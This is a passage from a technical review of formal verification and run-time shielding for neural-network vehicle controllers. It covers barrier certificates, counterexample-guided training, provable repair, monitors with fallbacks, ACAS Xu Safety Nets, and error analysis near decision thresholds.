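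None of the networks in *Failing with Grace* (Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos, 2023) eliminated the possible violations. The paper instead gives a limit on how far the robot could enter forbidden space in one step, and a map of where this could happen. The published version leaves limits over several steps to future work.

### Turning counterexamples into training data

Another method alternates between training and verification.

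1. **Train.** Fit the network to the labelled states.
2. **Verify.** Run a solver that looks for violations over whole regions.
3. **Add data.** Label each counterexample correctly and add it to the training set, often with other points from the same region.
4. **Repeat.** Stop when the solver proves that no violation remains.

An analytic rule makes the third step cheap, because it can label each counterexample and any number of nearby states.

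The loop of training and verification may never finish. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, describe deadlocks in which correcting the network at some points causes violations at others. To help avoid these deadlocks, they used a second network to suggest control actions during training. When the loop does finish, the guarantee comes entirely from the final verification, and the earlier rounds only make that verification more likely to succeed.

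### Several controllers for different starting states

It may be hard for one network to handle every starting state safely. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik therefore allow several controllers, each verified for some of the starting states.

They first train a single controller by reinforcement learning, with a loss that also penalizes overlap between the bounds on the vehicle's future states and an unsafe region. Training begins with safety after one step and gradually extends to more. The program keeps a record of regions that came close to danger at earlier steps, so that later training doesn't undo what the controller has learned.

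A solver then checks the controller from every starting region. The program saves the controller for the regions that pass and groups the failing regions by the kind of violation, such as hitting a particular obstacle. It retrains a copy of the controller for each group, verifies the copies, and repeats the process until every starting state has a verified controller. In use, the system looks up the controller that matches the starting state and uses it for the whole run.

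Wu and colleagues compared this method with six others on five simulated tasks. The table shows how many steps each method could verify from all starting states, and its average reward over ten runs.

| Task | State variables | Steps verified | Best of the other methods | Reward | Highest reward among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Avoiding moving obstacles by car | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
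| Drone in two dimensions, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Drone in two dimensions, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Drone in three dimensions, fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

Lane following needed one controller. The car among moving obstacles needed two, and the two-dimensional drone needed four with fixed obstacles and two with moving ones. The loss in reward was large only for lane following, where the reward was 44% below that of the best other method.

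Full runs lasted 500 steps, so the proofs covered at most the first sixth of a run. Wu and colleagues also simulated each task from ten million starting states and found no safety violations over the full 500 steps. If those starting states were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in ten million. The proofs and the simulations both apply to a neural network's approximation of each vehicle's motion.

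### Learning a barrier function with the controller

A controller verified for 80 steps may still crash on the 81st. A barrier function removes the time limit. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, trained two networks together: a controller *u*(*x*) and a barrier function *B*(*x*). If the state *x* changes at the rate *f*(*x*, *u*), the two must satisfy

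$$\begin{aligned}
B(x)&\ge 0 &&\text{at every starting state}\\
B(x)&<0 &&\text{at every unsafe state}\\
\nabla B(x)\cdot f(x,u(x))&>0 &&\text{wherever } B(x)=0
\end{aligned}$$

The left side of the third line is the rate at which *B* changes as the vehicle moves. The first two conditions must hold throughout the starting and unsafe regions, but the third is needed only on the boundary of the safe set. Zhao and colleagues use the opposite sign for *B*, which doesn't change the argument.

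To see why these conditions are enough, suppose the vehicle starts with *B* ≥ 0 and later reaches an unsafe state, where *B* is negative. Since *B* changes continuously, there must be a last moment before then when it is zero. After that moment it is negative, so it can't have been rising at that moment. But the third condition requires it to be rising then, so the vehicle can never reach an unsafe state.

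An obvious barrier for the car, the spare room *B* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*), fails the strict inequality because full braking only keeps it constant. A barrier designed for slightly weaker brakes satisfies the inequality while the car is moving. If the car can brake at 5 m/s² but *B* is calculated with 4 m/s², then *B* = *d* − *v*²/8. At 20 m/s the boundary is at 50 metres, where *B* rises by 5 metres per second under full braking. But the set then excludes states between 40 and 50 metres from which the car could still stop.

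The training loss turns each condition into a penalty at sampled states:

$$c_1\sum_{\text{starting}}\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon_1-B)+c_2\sum_{\text{unsafe}}\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon_2+B)+c_3\sum_{|B|\le\varepsilon_4}\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon_3-\nabla B\cdot f)$$

The *c*'s are weights, and the first three *ε*'s are safety margins. Sampled states almost never fall exactly on the boundary, so the last sum covers a thin band around it. When the loss reaches zero, a solver checks the original conditions throughout each region.

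In one test, a car moving at constant speed had to stay within 5 units of a straight path. The controller had 5 hidden units and the barrier had 10. The first controller and barrier reached zero loss but failed verification. Raising *ε*₃ from 0 to 0.01 and retraining produced a pair that passed. Zhao and colleagues also verified controllers for four other systems.

| System | State variables | Average training time | Verification time |
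|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a path | 2 | 26 s | 8 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 219 s | 15 s |
| Duffing oscillator | 2 | 219 s | 5 s |
| Bicycle | 3 | 766 s | 1,345 s |
| Mathematical test system | 3 | 891 s | 6,071 s |

A verified controller can still perform poorly. The first verified controller kept the car within its limits but left it far from the path. Adding loss terms that rewarded settling on the path produced a controller that brought the car close to the path.

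### Checking the barrier everywhere or only on the boundary

Wang and colleagues use a different third condition:

$$\max_{u}\ \nabla B(x)\cdot f(x,u)\ge-\gamma B(x)$$

where γ is a positive constant. This must hold at every permitted state, and not only on the boundary. It lets *B* fall quickly when the vehicle is well inside the safe set, but more slowly near the edge. It also requires only that some available action work, so a controller still has to choose such an action. Wang and colleagues warn that even a network with zero training loss may violate this condition almost everywhere. Their verifier therefore uses branch and bound to check the inequality over all permitted states, and any boxes that still fail supply new training points.

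To check only the boundary of a ReLU barrier, a verifier must first find it. The boundary is made of flat pieces, and the verifier has to check each piece as well as the edges where pieces meet, because the gradient is undefined at those edges. In *SEEV*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues added a term to the loss that discourages unnecessary pieces. In a six-variable problem where one spacecraft approaches another, this cut the number of pieces in one network from more than 6,000 to 627 without shrinking the safe set. In one of the obstacle-avoidance tests, the same term shrank the safe set by about 6%.

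Zhang and colleagues also feed counterexamples back into the training data. Their verifier took 22.4 seconds on the largest network for an eight-variable test system, while each of three earlier methods ran for more than three hours without finishing.

### Extracting an invariant set from a learned barrier

A learned barrier may fail in some places and work in others. Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025), in *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, look for a part of the safe set on which it provably works. They consider vehicles that move in discrete steps, with *F*(*x*) as the next state under the controller. In the sign convention used above, their condition is

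$$B(F(x))\ge\gamma B(x)\quad\text{throughout the set, for some }\gamma\ge0$$

Checking only the boundary would not be enough, because a vehicle 3 metres inside it that moves 10 metres per step could end up outside without being on the boundary at any step.

The algorithm has three stages.

1. **Find reliable boxes.** Divide the permitted states into boxes and bound *B* at the next state. Keep a box if *B* is certain to be non-negative there after one step. Otherwise divide it again, down to a minimum size.
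2. **Trace a connected set.** Start from a point where *B* is positive and move from one linear piece of the barrier to the next, collecting the connected region where *B* is non-negative. This region must lie entirely inside the reliable boxes.
3. **Rule out jumps.** Show that *B* is negative everywhere else that the vehicle could reach in one step. Otherwise it could jump to a separate region where *B* is also non-negative but which may not be safe.

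After one step from the traced region, *B* is still non-negative. Every state reachable in one step where *B* is non-negative lies in the same region, so the vehicle never leaves it.

On a laptop, the first stage took 1.2 seconds for an inverted pendulum and 9.5 seconds for a bicycle. The other two took 8.3 and 8.8 seconds. Zhao and colleagues took about 22 minutes to verify a bicycle barrier of the same size, but the times aren't directly comparable because they checked the bicycle's equations, while Vaisi and colleagues checked a neural network trained on 2,000 samples of its motion. The proof by Vaisi and colleagues therefore applies to that learned model.

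The method also requires a barrier with only one hidden layer. With two inputs, doubling the barrier from 32 to 64 units roughly quadrupled the time for the later stages, and the time grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Even when the method succeeds, the region it finds may leave out some of the intended starting states, because the algorithm searches for any invariant region around the chosen point.

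### Repairing the weights directly

*Provable repair* changes a trained network's weights so that a stated property is guaranteed to hold. In the worst case it is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance efficiently. Kheterpal and Jeannin explain that if only the last layer changes, the problem becomes a *linear program*, which is much easier to solve. The earlier layers then produce fixed numbers for any given input, and each score depends linearly on the last layer's weights.

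The braking network that wrongly accelerated below 41 metres and above 49 makes a simple example. Write its last layer as

$$m=p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+q\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)+c$$

with *p* = *q* = 1 and *c* = −0.8. The aim is to keep *m* at or below −0.1 from 40 to 50 metres, where *x* = (*d* − 45)/5 runs from −1 to 1. The function is linear on each side of *x* = 0, so its maximum must be at −1, 0 or 1. Three conditions therefore cover the whole range:

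$$q+c\le-0.1,\qquad c\le-0.1,\qquad p+c\le-0.1$$

Lowering *c* from −0.8 to −1.1 is the smallest total change that satisfies them. The network then brakes throughout the range. It also brakes from 50 to 50.5 metres, where it used to accelerate, because *c* affects the output for every input. This is harmless here, but in a network with many inputs, a repair could make good decisions worse elsewhere. Repairing the last layer may also be impossible, for instance if the earlier layers produce the same numbers for two states that need different actions.

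Researchers have used the repair tools PRDNN and APRNN to correct counterexamples in some ACAS Xu networks. Kheterpal and Jeannin note that the tools can handle only a limited number of inputs.

### The cost of safe training

In 2023, Kheterpal and Jeannin proposed measuring the drawbacks of safe training when compressing the ACAS Xu table. They worried that training under a strict safety constraint could get stuck, because reaching better weights may require passing through unsafe ones. They planned to compare three methods.

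- Add a penalty to the loss based on the distance between the region where the network gives each advisory and the region where that advisory is proved safe.
- Allow unsafe outputs for a fixed number of training rounds, then return to the last safe weights if violations persist.
- Use a verifier's bounds to adjust the last layer during training so that its outputs stay within the permitted range.

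For each method, the researchers planned to record the final loss relative to an unconstrained network, the number of properties proved, and the training time. The experiments were still in progress, so the proposal has no results on which method adds the least loss and training time.

Results from other systems partly answer the question. The original loss rose by 6 to 7% in the robot experiment of Vlantis and colleagues, and reward fell sharply in one of the five tasks Wu and colleagues tested. Neither experiment involved training a network to copy a table of scores. For ACAS Xu, a higher loss would also be hard to interpret. Jeannin and colleagues found states in which the ACAS X table gave an unsafe advisory although a safe one existed. If the ACAS Xu table has similar faults, a network that satisfies the rule must differ from the table in those states, which would raise the loss while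 making the network safer.

Critics also object to the amount of computation. Each round of training requires new bounds, and Wu and colleagues found that bounding many steps at once could exceed a graphics processor's memory. They reduced the problem by computing the bounds in stages. Supporters can reply that engineers do this computation before deployment and that it makes the final proof easier. The lane-following results support this reply. Controllers trained by the other methods kept the car safe in more than 99.9% of runs from sampled starting states, but the solver could verify them for no more than eight steps, compared with 80 for the controller trained with bounds.

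The small size of the test systems is a more serious problem. Most of the barrier experiments had two or three state variables, and the proofs for the twelve-variable drone covered only 15 steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the computation needed for their verification grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Many collision-avoidance problems are small too, since the braking car has two variables and each ACAS Xu network has five inputs. But the controllers that Zhao and colleagues verified had only five hidden units, while each ACAS Xu benchmark network has 300, so their results don't show that the same method would work on a full aircraft controller.

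Critics are right that a penalty reduces violations without excluding them. Even the best network of Vlantis and colleagues kept about 15% of its original volume of possible violations. Supporters treat the penalty as preparation for a proof, and if the proof succeeds, the objection no longer matters. If the proof fails, engineers can restrict the vehicle to the states where safety is proved, provided that those states include the encounters it will face and that it can't leave them.

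## The view that the rule should stay in charge at run time

Engineers who label training examples with an analytic rule can also install that rule in the vehicle and use it to test each of the network's decisions before the vehicle acts on it. The network then doesn't have to be perfect, because the vehicle carries out only the decisions that pass. Kopylov and colleagues take this view of their off-road vehicle and point out that the same check would work with any other controller.

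Checking one decision in one state is also much easier than proving something about every state. For the braking car, the check is a single comparison between a distance and a threshold.

### A monitor with a fallback

A *run-time monitor* tests the network's action against the rule. If the action fails, the monitor replaces it with a *fallback*, an action engineers chose in advance. The system repeats four steps in every control period.

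1. Measure the state.
2. Run the network and take its best-scoring action.
3. Test that action against the rule, for example with a condition that ModelPlex derived from a proved program.
4. Carry out the action if it passes. Otherwise, carry out the fallback.

The earlier car is travelling at 20 m/s and is now 50 metres from the obstacle, with *b* = 5 m/s² and *T* = 0.5 s. In this example, it can also brake gently. An action with acceleration *a* is safe if the distance meets the earlier condition for accelerating, with *a* in place of *A*. The scores in the table are invented.

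| Action | Network's score | Distance needed | Safe at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 0.9 | More than 54.35 m | No |
| Hold speed | 0.7 | More than 50 m | No |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 0.4 | More than 45.85 m | Yes |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 0.1 | More than 40 m | Yes |

The network outputs a command to accelerate, so the monitor applies full braking instead. Half a second later, the car is 40.6 metres away and travelling at 17.5 m/s, with 10 metres more than it needs to stop. If the network kept outputting that command, the monitor would brake fully for 1.5 seconds and then let the car speed up again from 12.5 m/s, which would be safe but unpleasant for passengers.

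The check also assumes that the vehicle moves as the rule's model predicts. Kopylov and colleagues successfully tested their monitor in a simulation with instant steering, but could not yet use it on the real vehicle, which responds differently.

### A shield that follows the network's ranking

A *shield* can make more use of the network by choosing its favourite among the safe actions. (Many researchers also call a monitor with a fallback a shield.)

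1. Measure the state.
2. Test every available action against the rule and list the ones that pass.
3. Run the network and carry out the highest-scoring action on the list.
4. If the list is empty, carry out an emergency action.

At 50 metres, accelerating and holding speed both fail, so the shield brakes gently. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes such a shield, which takes the first safe action in the controller's ranking and picks one outside the ranking only if every ranked action is unsafe. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the shield can use a projection, which moves an unsafe action to a nearby safe one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers both versions.

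Half a second after the gentler choice, the car is 40.25 metres away at 19 m/s, with 4.15 metres to spare instead of 10. Braking gently again would require more than 41.65 metres, so the shield now has to brake fully. The gentler choice only delayed the hard braking. For a smooth stop, the network would have to start slowing down earlier.

### When no safe action exists

Both designs need at least one action that passes the check. The car always has one in a safe state, because full braking preserves its spare room. For other systems, someone has to prove that such an action exists. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) requires this proof for every shield. Kopylov and colleagues proved that in any safe state, their vehicle has either reached its waypoint or can still steer safely towards it.

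Such a proof doesn't help a vehicle that is already outside the safe states. If a pedestrian steps into the road 35 metres ahead of a car at 20 m/s, no action satisfies the rule. Engineers have to choose an emergency action for this case, such as full braking. Kopylov and colleagues met a similar problem when the route planner gave their vehicle waypoints that it could not safely reach. They concluded that unless the planner avoids such waypoints, the controller has to act as safely as it can, with no guarantee.

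Shielding is harder for aircraft because they cannot stop and wait. In some encounters, no advisory guarantees that the aircraft will avoid a collision, so the shield needs another way to rank the advisories, such as the scores in an ACAS X table.

A fallback can also lose its guarantee if the model is wrong. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe AI for CPS*, add a second monitor that compares the vehicle's actual motion with the model's prediction. While the two match, a learning program may choose only among the actions that the first monitor approves. While they differ, it may choose any action, because the safety proof no longer applies. A refined version rewards the program for reducing the mismatch, which in experiments quickly brought the system back to states that the model covered.

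Another option is a *recovery policy*, which engineers train to bring the vehicle back from risky states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends it when recognizing danger is easier than finding the best action. But a trained recovery policy can make mistakes too, so it is a weaker safeguard than a fallback that has been proven safe.

### Shields that intervene too often

Every intervention replaces an action that the network chose for comfort or progress. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch therefore considers frequent interventions undesirable, even when each one is safe.

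One cause is an overcautious rule. Kopylov and colleagues' first definition of a safe state excluded too many of the planner's waypoints, so they relaxed it and spent several person-months proving the new version.

A network can also learn behavior that conflicts with its shield. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares controllers trained with a shield against controllers given one only after training, on problems that include cruise control. Those trained with a shield performed better. The others could learn a strategy that relied on unsafe actions, and the shield then disrupted that strategy.

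A network trained with a shield doesn't necessarily learn to act safely without it. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), controllers failed to learn the safety constraints when the shield blocked unsafe actions without sending any signal to the learning program. Learning improved when the program also received a penalty of 100 for each blocked action. Mitsch suggests rewarding the network based on the margin by which each action passes or fails the safety check.

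Rule-based training labels already mark the unsafe actions, so a shield should rarely need to override a network trained on them, and mostly near the boundary between safe and unsafe states. With several vehicles, the shield can also limit disruption by changing as few vehicles' actions as possible, a criterion that *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022) describes.

### Shields that adapt to measurements

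A rule may be cautious only because engineers don't know enough about the vehicle. If they are unsure how well its brakes will work, they have to assume the worst, so the shield intervenes early. Feng and colleagues' shields start with wide bounds on such unknowns and narrow them as measurements come in. The designer proves the rule safe once for all permitted bounds, so the vehicle needs no new proof on the road.

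Suppose the car measures its deceleration under full braking *n* times. The measurements average 5 m/s², and their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation *σ* of 0.5 m/s². A cautious lower limit on the true braking power is then

$$b_{\text{low}}=\bar b-\frac{z_\varepsilon\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

where *b̄* is the average and *ε* the accepted probability that the limit is too high. For *ε* equal to one in a million, *z* is about 4.75. A single measurement of 5 m/s² gives a limit of 2.6 m/s², and 25 measurements with the same average give 4.5 m/s². The stopping distance that the shield assumes at 20 m/s falls from 76 metres to 44.

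Each new limit carries a small risk of error. The system therefore starts with a *safety budget*, a total probability of failure that the designer accepts, and subtracts *ε* for every limit it computes this way. When the budget runs out, the system keeps its current limits.

The system also has to prevent cherry-picking, because a learning program with access to the measured values might keep only those that suggested strong brakes. The program therefore chooses which measurements to combine without access to their values, and the system never reuses a measurement in a later control period. Feng and colleagues proved that, if the model is right, the vehicle stays safe throughout the run with probability at least one minus the budget.

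They tested the method in simulation, with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. In one task, a train carried goods up and down a hill, and in another, a train had to stop on tracks of unknown slope. A robot had to find a bridge across a river at night. An aircraft met an intruder that might or might not be following ACAS X advice. In the table, the return is the average total reward in testing, and the crash counts are averages for controllers with no shield.

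| Problem | Return, no shield | Return, fixed shield | Return, adaptive shield | Crashes in training, no shield | Crashes in testing, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| Train, irregular tracks and accurate sensors | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 102.7 | 0.0 |
| Train, regular tracks and noisy sensors | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| Robot at a river | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
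| Aircraft and intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

No controller crashed with either kind of shield during training or testing. The adaptive shield also recovered at least half of the return lost with the fixed shield. In the aircraft problem, it allowed a milder manoeuvre once the system had inferred that the intruder was also trying to avoid a collision. In the river problem, the fixed shield prevented the robot from learning the task.

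The simulated vehicles obeyed the shields' models, so the proofs implied that they would not crash. The absence of crashes is therefore no evidence that real trains or aircraft would obey those models. Shielding added at most 15% to the running time in training. Of the 32 required proofs, 27 were automatic or needed only trivial guidance, and an experienced user could complete each of the others in less than an hour.

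### Safety Nets

A monitor cannot use a table that is too large to store on board. A *Safety Net* stores only the entries that the network gets wrong, which a program finds before deployment by comparing the network with the whole table. In the version by Christensen and colleagues, the system takes these steps for each decision.

1. Round the measured state to the nearest grid point.
2. Look for that point among the stored exceptions.
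3. If it is there, issue the stored advisory.
4. Otherwise, run the network and issue its advisory.

The combined system matches the table at every grid point, however poor the network is. A worse network only means more exceptions to store.

The original Safety Net, for the turning advisories of ACAS Xu, worked with boxes instead of points. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, fixed the countdown at zero and the two aircraft's speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second. That left range, bearing and relative heading, which they divided into 304,000 boxes with table entries at the corners. A box passed if

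$$\text{advisories}_{\text{network}}(\text{box})\subseteq\text{advisories}_{\text{table}}(\text{box})$$

The left side contains every advisory the network could issue anywhere in the box, and the right side contains those the table gives at the box's corners. The team first used DeepPoly, a fast but incomplete tool based on *abstract interpretation*, which encloses the network's possible outputs in a simple shape. They passed the undecided boxes to the solvers Reluplex and Planet, and put any box that still failed into the Safety Net.

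The two network designs the team selected agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. Pagetti, a member of the team, later reported results for four sets of networks in *CertifAI* (2023). The share of the 304,000 boxes proved ranged from 84% to 94%, and verification took between 26 minutes and five days. The fastest set was proved in 92% of boxes, so choosing networks that are easy to verify can save a lot of time while proving nearly as many boxes.

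Allowing the two speeds to vary raised the number of boxes to about 36 million. The fastest set took three days and left about 7% of the boxes unproved. Checking grid points is simpler because a program only has to run the network on each one. Christensen and colleagues checked them for all countdown values in both HCAS and VCAS, although HCAS still has fixed speeds.

### Inputs between grid points

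The two versions make different promises about a state that falls between grid points.

| | Boxes, 2021 | Grid points, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the network receives | The measured state | The nearest grid point |
| Guarantee where the network passed | An advisory that the table gives at a corner of the box | The table's advisory for the nearest grid point |
| What happens where it failed | The system uses stored table entries for the box | The system uses the stored advisory for that point |

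The HCAS grid has points at 2,000 and 3,000 feet, so the 2026 version treats an intruder at 2,600 feet as 400 feet farther away than it is. Bearings are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. A box-based system would avoid this rounding. If the table advised a strong left turn at every corner of a proved box, the network would have to advise one everywhere in the box. Damour and colleagues found that 87% of their boxes had the same advisory at every corner. In the others, the network may switch between the corner advisories anywhere inside the box.

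Neither version exactly reproduces a system that blends the scores of neighbouring table entries. Blending can favour an advisory that doesn't have the best score at any of those entries, such as one that comes a close second at all of them. The "100% correct" guarantee of Christensen and colleagues therefore applies to the rounded system. Engineers would need a closed-loop analysis such as Bak and Tran's to find out whether the rounding itself could cause a collision.

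### Why have a network at all?

A rule that can overrule the network could also control the vehicle on its own. A car that accelerates whenever the braking rule allows, and otherwise brakes fully, never hits the obstacle and needs no training. A network that has only learned to copy the rule's safe and unsafe labels adds nothing to this car, so a network is worth including only if it supplies something the rule lacks.

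A network may make the ride more comfortable. Without one to choose among the safe actions, the car would alternate between speeding up and braking hard. Kopylov and colleagues wanted a network because their vehicle's existing controller was slow, followed complex paths poorly and felt "somewhat robotic". The team that evaluated the network found that it was faster and stayed closer to the planned path, but sometimes accelerated too hard. They compared it to a student driver. These are impressions from one vehicle, but they support using a network to choose among several safe actions. The network makes no difference when full braking is the only safe action.

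For aircraft, the equivalent benefit is fewer needless alerts. A network can preserve the ACAS X balance between alerts and collision risk if it is trained on the ACAS X scores, or on the advisories ranked best by those scores, but not if it is trained only on safe and unsafe labels.

Speed is a good reason to use a network when finding an action takes much longer than checking one. For example, the network that Mestres and colleagues trained was about 30 times faster than solving an optimization problem at each step. The braking rule is already a short formula, so speed is no reason to add a network to it. Speed also matters little for HCAS and VCAS, which need only one advisory per second. On a workstation processor, their Safety Nets took 20 and 46 millionths of a second.

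That leaves memory, the original reason for putting networks into ACAS Xu.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Whole Safety Net | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Original score table | 40.6 MB | 1.22 GB |

Both Safety Nets fit into the 512 MB of a current flight computer. Christensen and colleagues compare them with the 4 GiB table needed for ACAS Xu, but that table covers a much larger problem. The Safety Nets are about eight and five times smaller than their own score tables. Storing the exceptions more compactly could reduce the VCAS system to an estimated 20 MiB.

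However, these Safety Nets reproduce only the winning advisory at each grid point, which a plain list could do without a network. At one byte per point, the list would take about 2.2 MB for HCAS and 36 MB for VCAS, less than either Safety Net as built. Packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the VCAS list to 18 MB, slightly below the 20 MiB estimate. Saving memory is therefore not a convincing reason to use networks in these two research systems, unless they also need the scores.

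The case is stronger for the full ACAS Xu problem, where a list for one portion would need about 1.2 GB at one byte per state, more than the flight computer can store. A Safety Net might fit, but Christensen and colleagues expect its networks and exceptions to grow considerably, and they have not built one at that scale.

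## Whether low loss predicts safe decisions away from the training points

Training reduces a network's average error on its training examples, but in use the network also receives other inputs. It must *interpolate* for inputs between training points and *extrapolate* for inputs outside their range. Even within that range, the controller's own actions can make some states far more common than they were in training, which is a form of *distribution shift*.

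Some people expect a controller that closely fits its training labels to make errors too small and too rare to matter, while those who ask for proof doubt that a low average loss can show this. The braking rule can be used to calculate how much harm a small error does.

### A one-metre error in the braking threshold

At 20 m/s, the car may accelerate only if the obstacle is more than 54.35 metres away. Suppose a network learns a threshold of 53.35 metres, 1 metre too low. It will mislabel 0.5% of test distances spread evenly from 0 to 200 metres.

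A car approaching at a steady 20 m/s covers 10 metres in each half-second control period. If its starting distance is random, the controller makes a decision inside the mislabelled one-metre stretch in about one approach in ten.

At the lower edge of that metre, the car accelerates for half a second, covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It is then 43.1 metres from the obstacle and needs 44.1 metres to stop. Even if it brakes fully from then on, it hits the obstacle at √(2 × 5 × 1), or about 3.2 m/s. Elsewhere in the metre, it still hits the obstacle, but at a lower speed. A network that is right at 99.5% of the test distances therefore causes a collision in about 10% of these approaches.

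If *w* is the width of the error and *R* the range of test distances, the two percentages are

$$\text{wrong labels}=\frac{w}{R},\qquad \text{approaches affected}=\frac{w}{vT}$$

Doubling the test range to 400 metres would halve the error rate without making the car any safer. If the car made decisions more often, a threshold error would affect more approaches. With a control period of 0.1 seconds, the car moves only 2 metres between decisions, so a threshold 1 metre too low would affect half of all approaches.

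Engineers can correct for the error by adding a metre to the learned threshold, provided they know that the error is no more than a metre at every speed. They can't determine this from the average loss.

### Why errors gather at the boundary

A safe-or-unsafe label jumps at the threshold, but a network's output is continuous and needs some distance to change from one value to the other. Suppose the labels are −1 for unsafe and 1 for safe, and the output rises linearly between them over 4 metres. If it crosses zero exactly at the threshold, its mean squared error over the 200 metres is 0.0067. If it crosses 1 metre too early, the error is 0.0117. Both are tiny compared with the error of 1 for a network that outputs zero everywhere, because the average covers all distances and the output differs from the labels only in a strip a few metres wide. Yet the second network causes the collisions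 described above.

Training on the margin instead of a yes-or-no label removes the jump, because the margin changes smoothly with distance. Some tables contain other jumps, such as the penalty that Julian and colleagues removed from the ACAS Xu training data.

Angles can add jumps that don't exist in the real encounter, such as the jump in bearing between −180° and 180° that Bak and Tran suspect of causing a collision. The sine and cosine of the angle have no such jump. *IP-GNO* (2026), which estimates voltage angles in power grids, uses them as a network's outputs. In a controlled comparison, the average error was 0.0748° with sine and cosine and 0.0711° with the plain angle, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. Using sine and cosine guards against errors at the jump but doesn't necessarily reduce the average error, so the average is a poor test of whether they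 are needed.

### Between the training points

A ReLU network is made of straight pieces, so it can only approximate a curve. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the unavoidable error. If a piece has width *h* and the curve has a constant second derivative *f*″, a line joining the curve's points at the two ends of the piece misses the curve by up to *f*″*h*²/8. The best possible line misses it by up to *f*″*h*²/16.

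For the car, the threshold for accelerating is

$$D(v)=\frac{v^2}{10}+0.7v+0.35$$

so *f*″ is 0.2. The table shows the largest errors for speeds from 0 to 30 m/s.

| Straight pieces | Width of each | Largest error, lines through exact points | Largest error, best possible lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 m/s | 2.5 m | 1.25 m |
| 6 | 5 m/s | 0.63 m | 0.31 m |
| 15 | 2 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| 30 | 1 m/s | 0.025 m | 0.013 m |

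By these figures, even a small network could represent the rule to within a few centimetres, which supports relying on fitting, but training doesn't necessarily find that network. Rocha and colleagues trained 24 small networks on the function *x*², and each network's largest error was 1.3 to 14.9 times the minimum possible for its number of pieces. If the same range applied to a 15-piece approximation of the braking threshold, the largest errors would be 6.5 to 75 centimetres.

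The direction of the error also matters. The threshold curves upwards, so a line joining two exact points on it lies above it and makes the car brake slightly early. The best-fitting line halves the largest error, but it does so by running below the curve near both ends of the piece, where the car would accelerate when it should brake.

More data reduces error mainly by putting the bends in better places. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with twelve hidden units on 5 to 150 evenly spaced points. As the number of points grew, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. A network also needs many more pieces when it has more curved inputs. Cutting the error by a factor of 100 takes about 10 times as many pieces with one curved input, 100 times as many with two, and 100,000 times as many with five.

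*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) describes more exactly what happens between training points when there is only one input. It considers networks with one hidden layer that pass through every training point with the smallest possible weights. Between two neighbouring points, such a network is straight if the data curve in opposite directions at the two points, and curves upwards if the data curve upwards at both. The braking threshold curves upwards at every speed, so in this case a good fit at the training points implies a good fit between them. A function that also curves upwards throughout and passes through exact thresholds 1 m/s apart can be at most 2.5 centimetres too high or 7.5 centimetres too low, except in the first and last intervals.

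That conclusion depends on the rule being simple and having one input. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 samples of a rapidly oscillating function, also with one input. The network's average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, about 68 times the average.

They also proved a lower bound on how many samples any method needs to recover an unknown ReLU network to within 1/1024 at every input. If the network has *d* inputs, *L* layers of up to 3*d* units, and weights no larger than *c*, the bound is

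$$m\ge\left(2\,c^{L}(3d)^{L-2}\right)^{d}$$

With *c* = 2, the bound is 9,216 samples for two inputs and three layers, but about 3 × 10⁴¹ for five inputs and seven layers. It applies even if each sample is chosen based on earlier ones.

The bound applies to the worst function that a network of that size could represent, when nothing else is known about the function. An analytic rule is a much easier case, because anyone who knows that the braking threshold is a quadratic function of speed can recover it from three exact values. Berner and colleagues say that their result doesn't rule out accurate training by methods that use such knowledge. Ordinary training on labelled points doesn't use it, even when the engineers have the formula.

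### More data near the boundary

Sampling near the threshold can improve a learned boundary far more than sampling the whole range. At 20 m/s, a thousand random distances between 0 and 200 metres leave an average gap of about 0.4 metres between the nearest examples on either side of the threshold, and the labels don't determine where in that gap the threshold lies. Drawing the thousand distances from within a metre of the threshold shrinks the average gap to about 4 millimetres.

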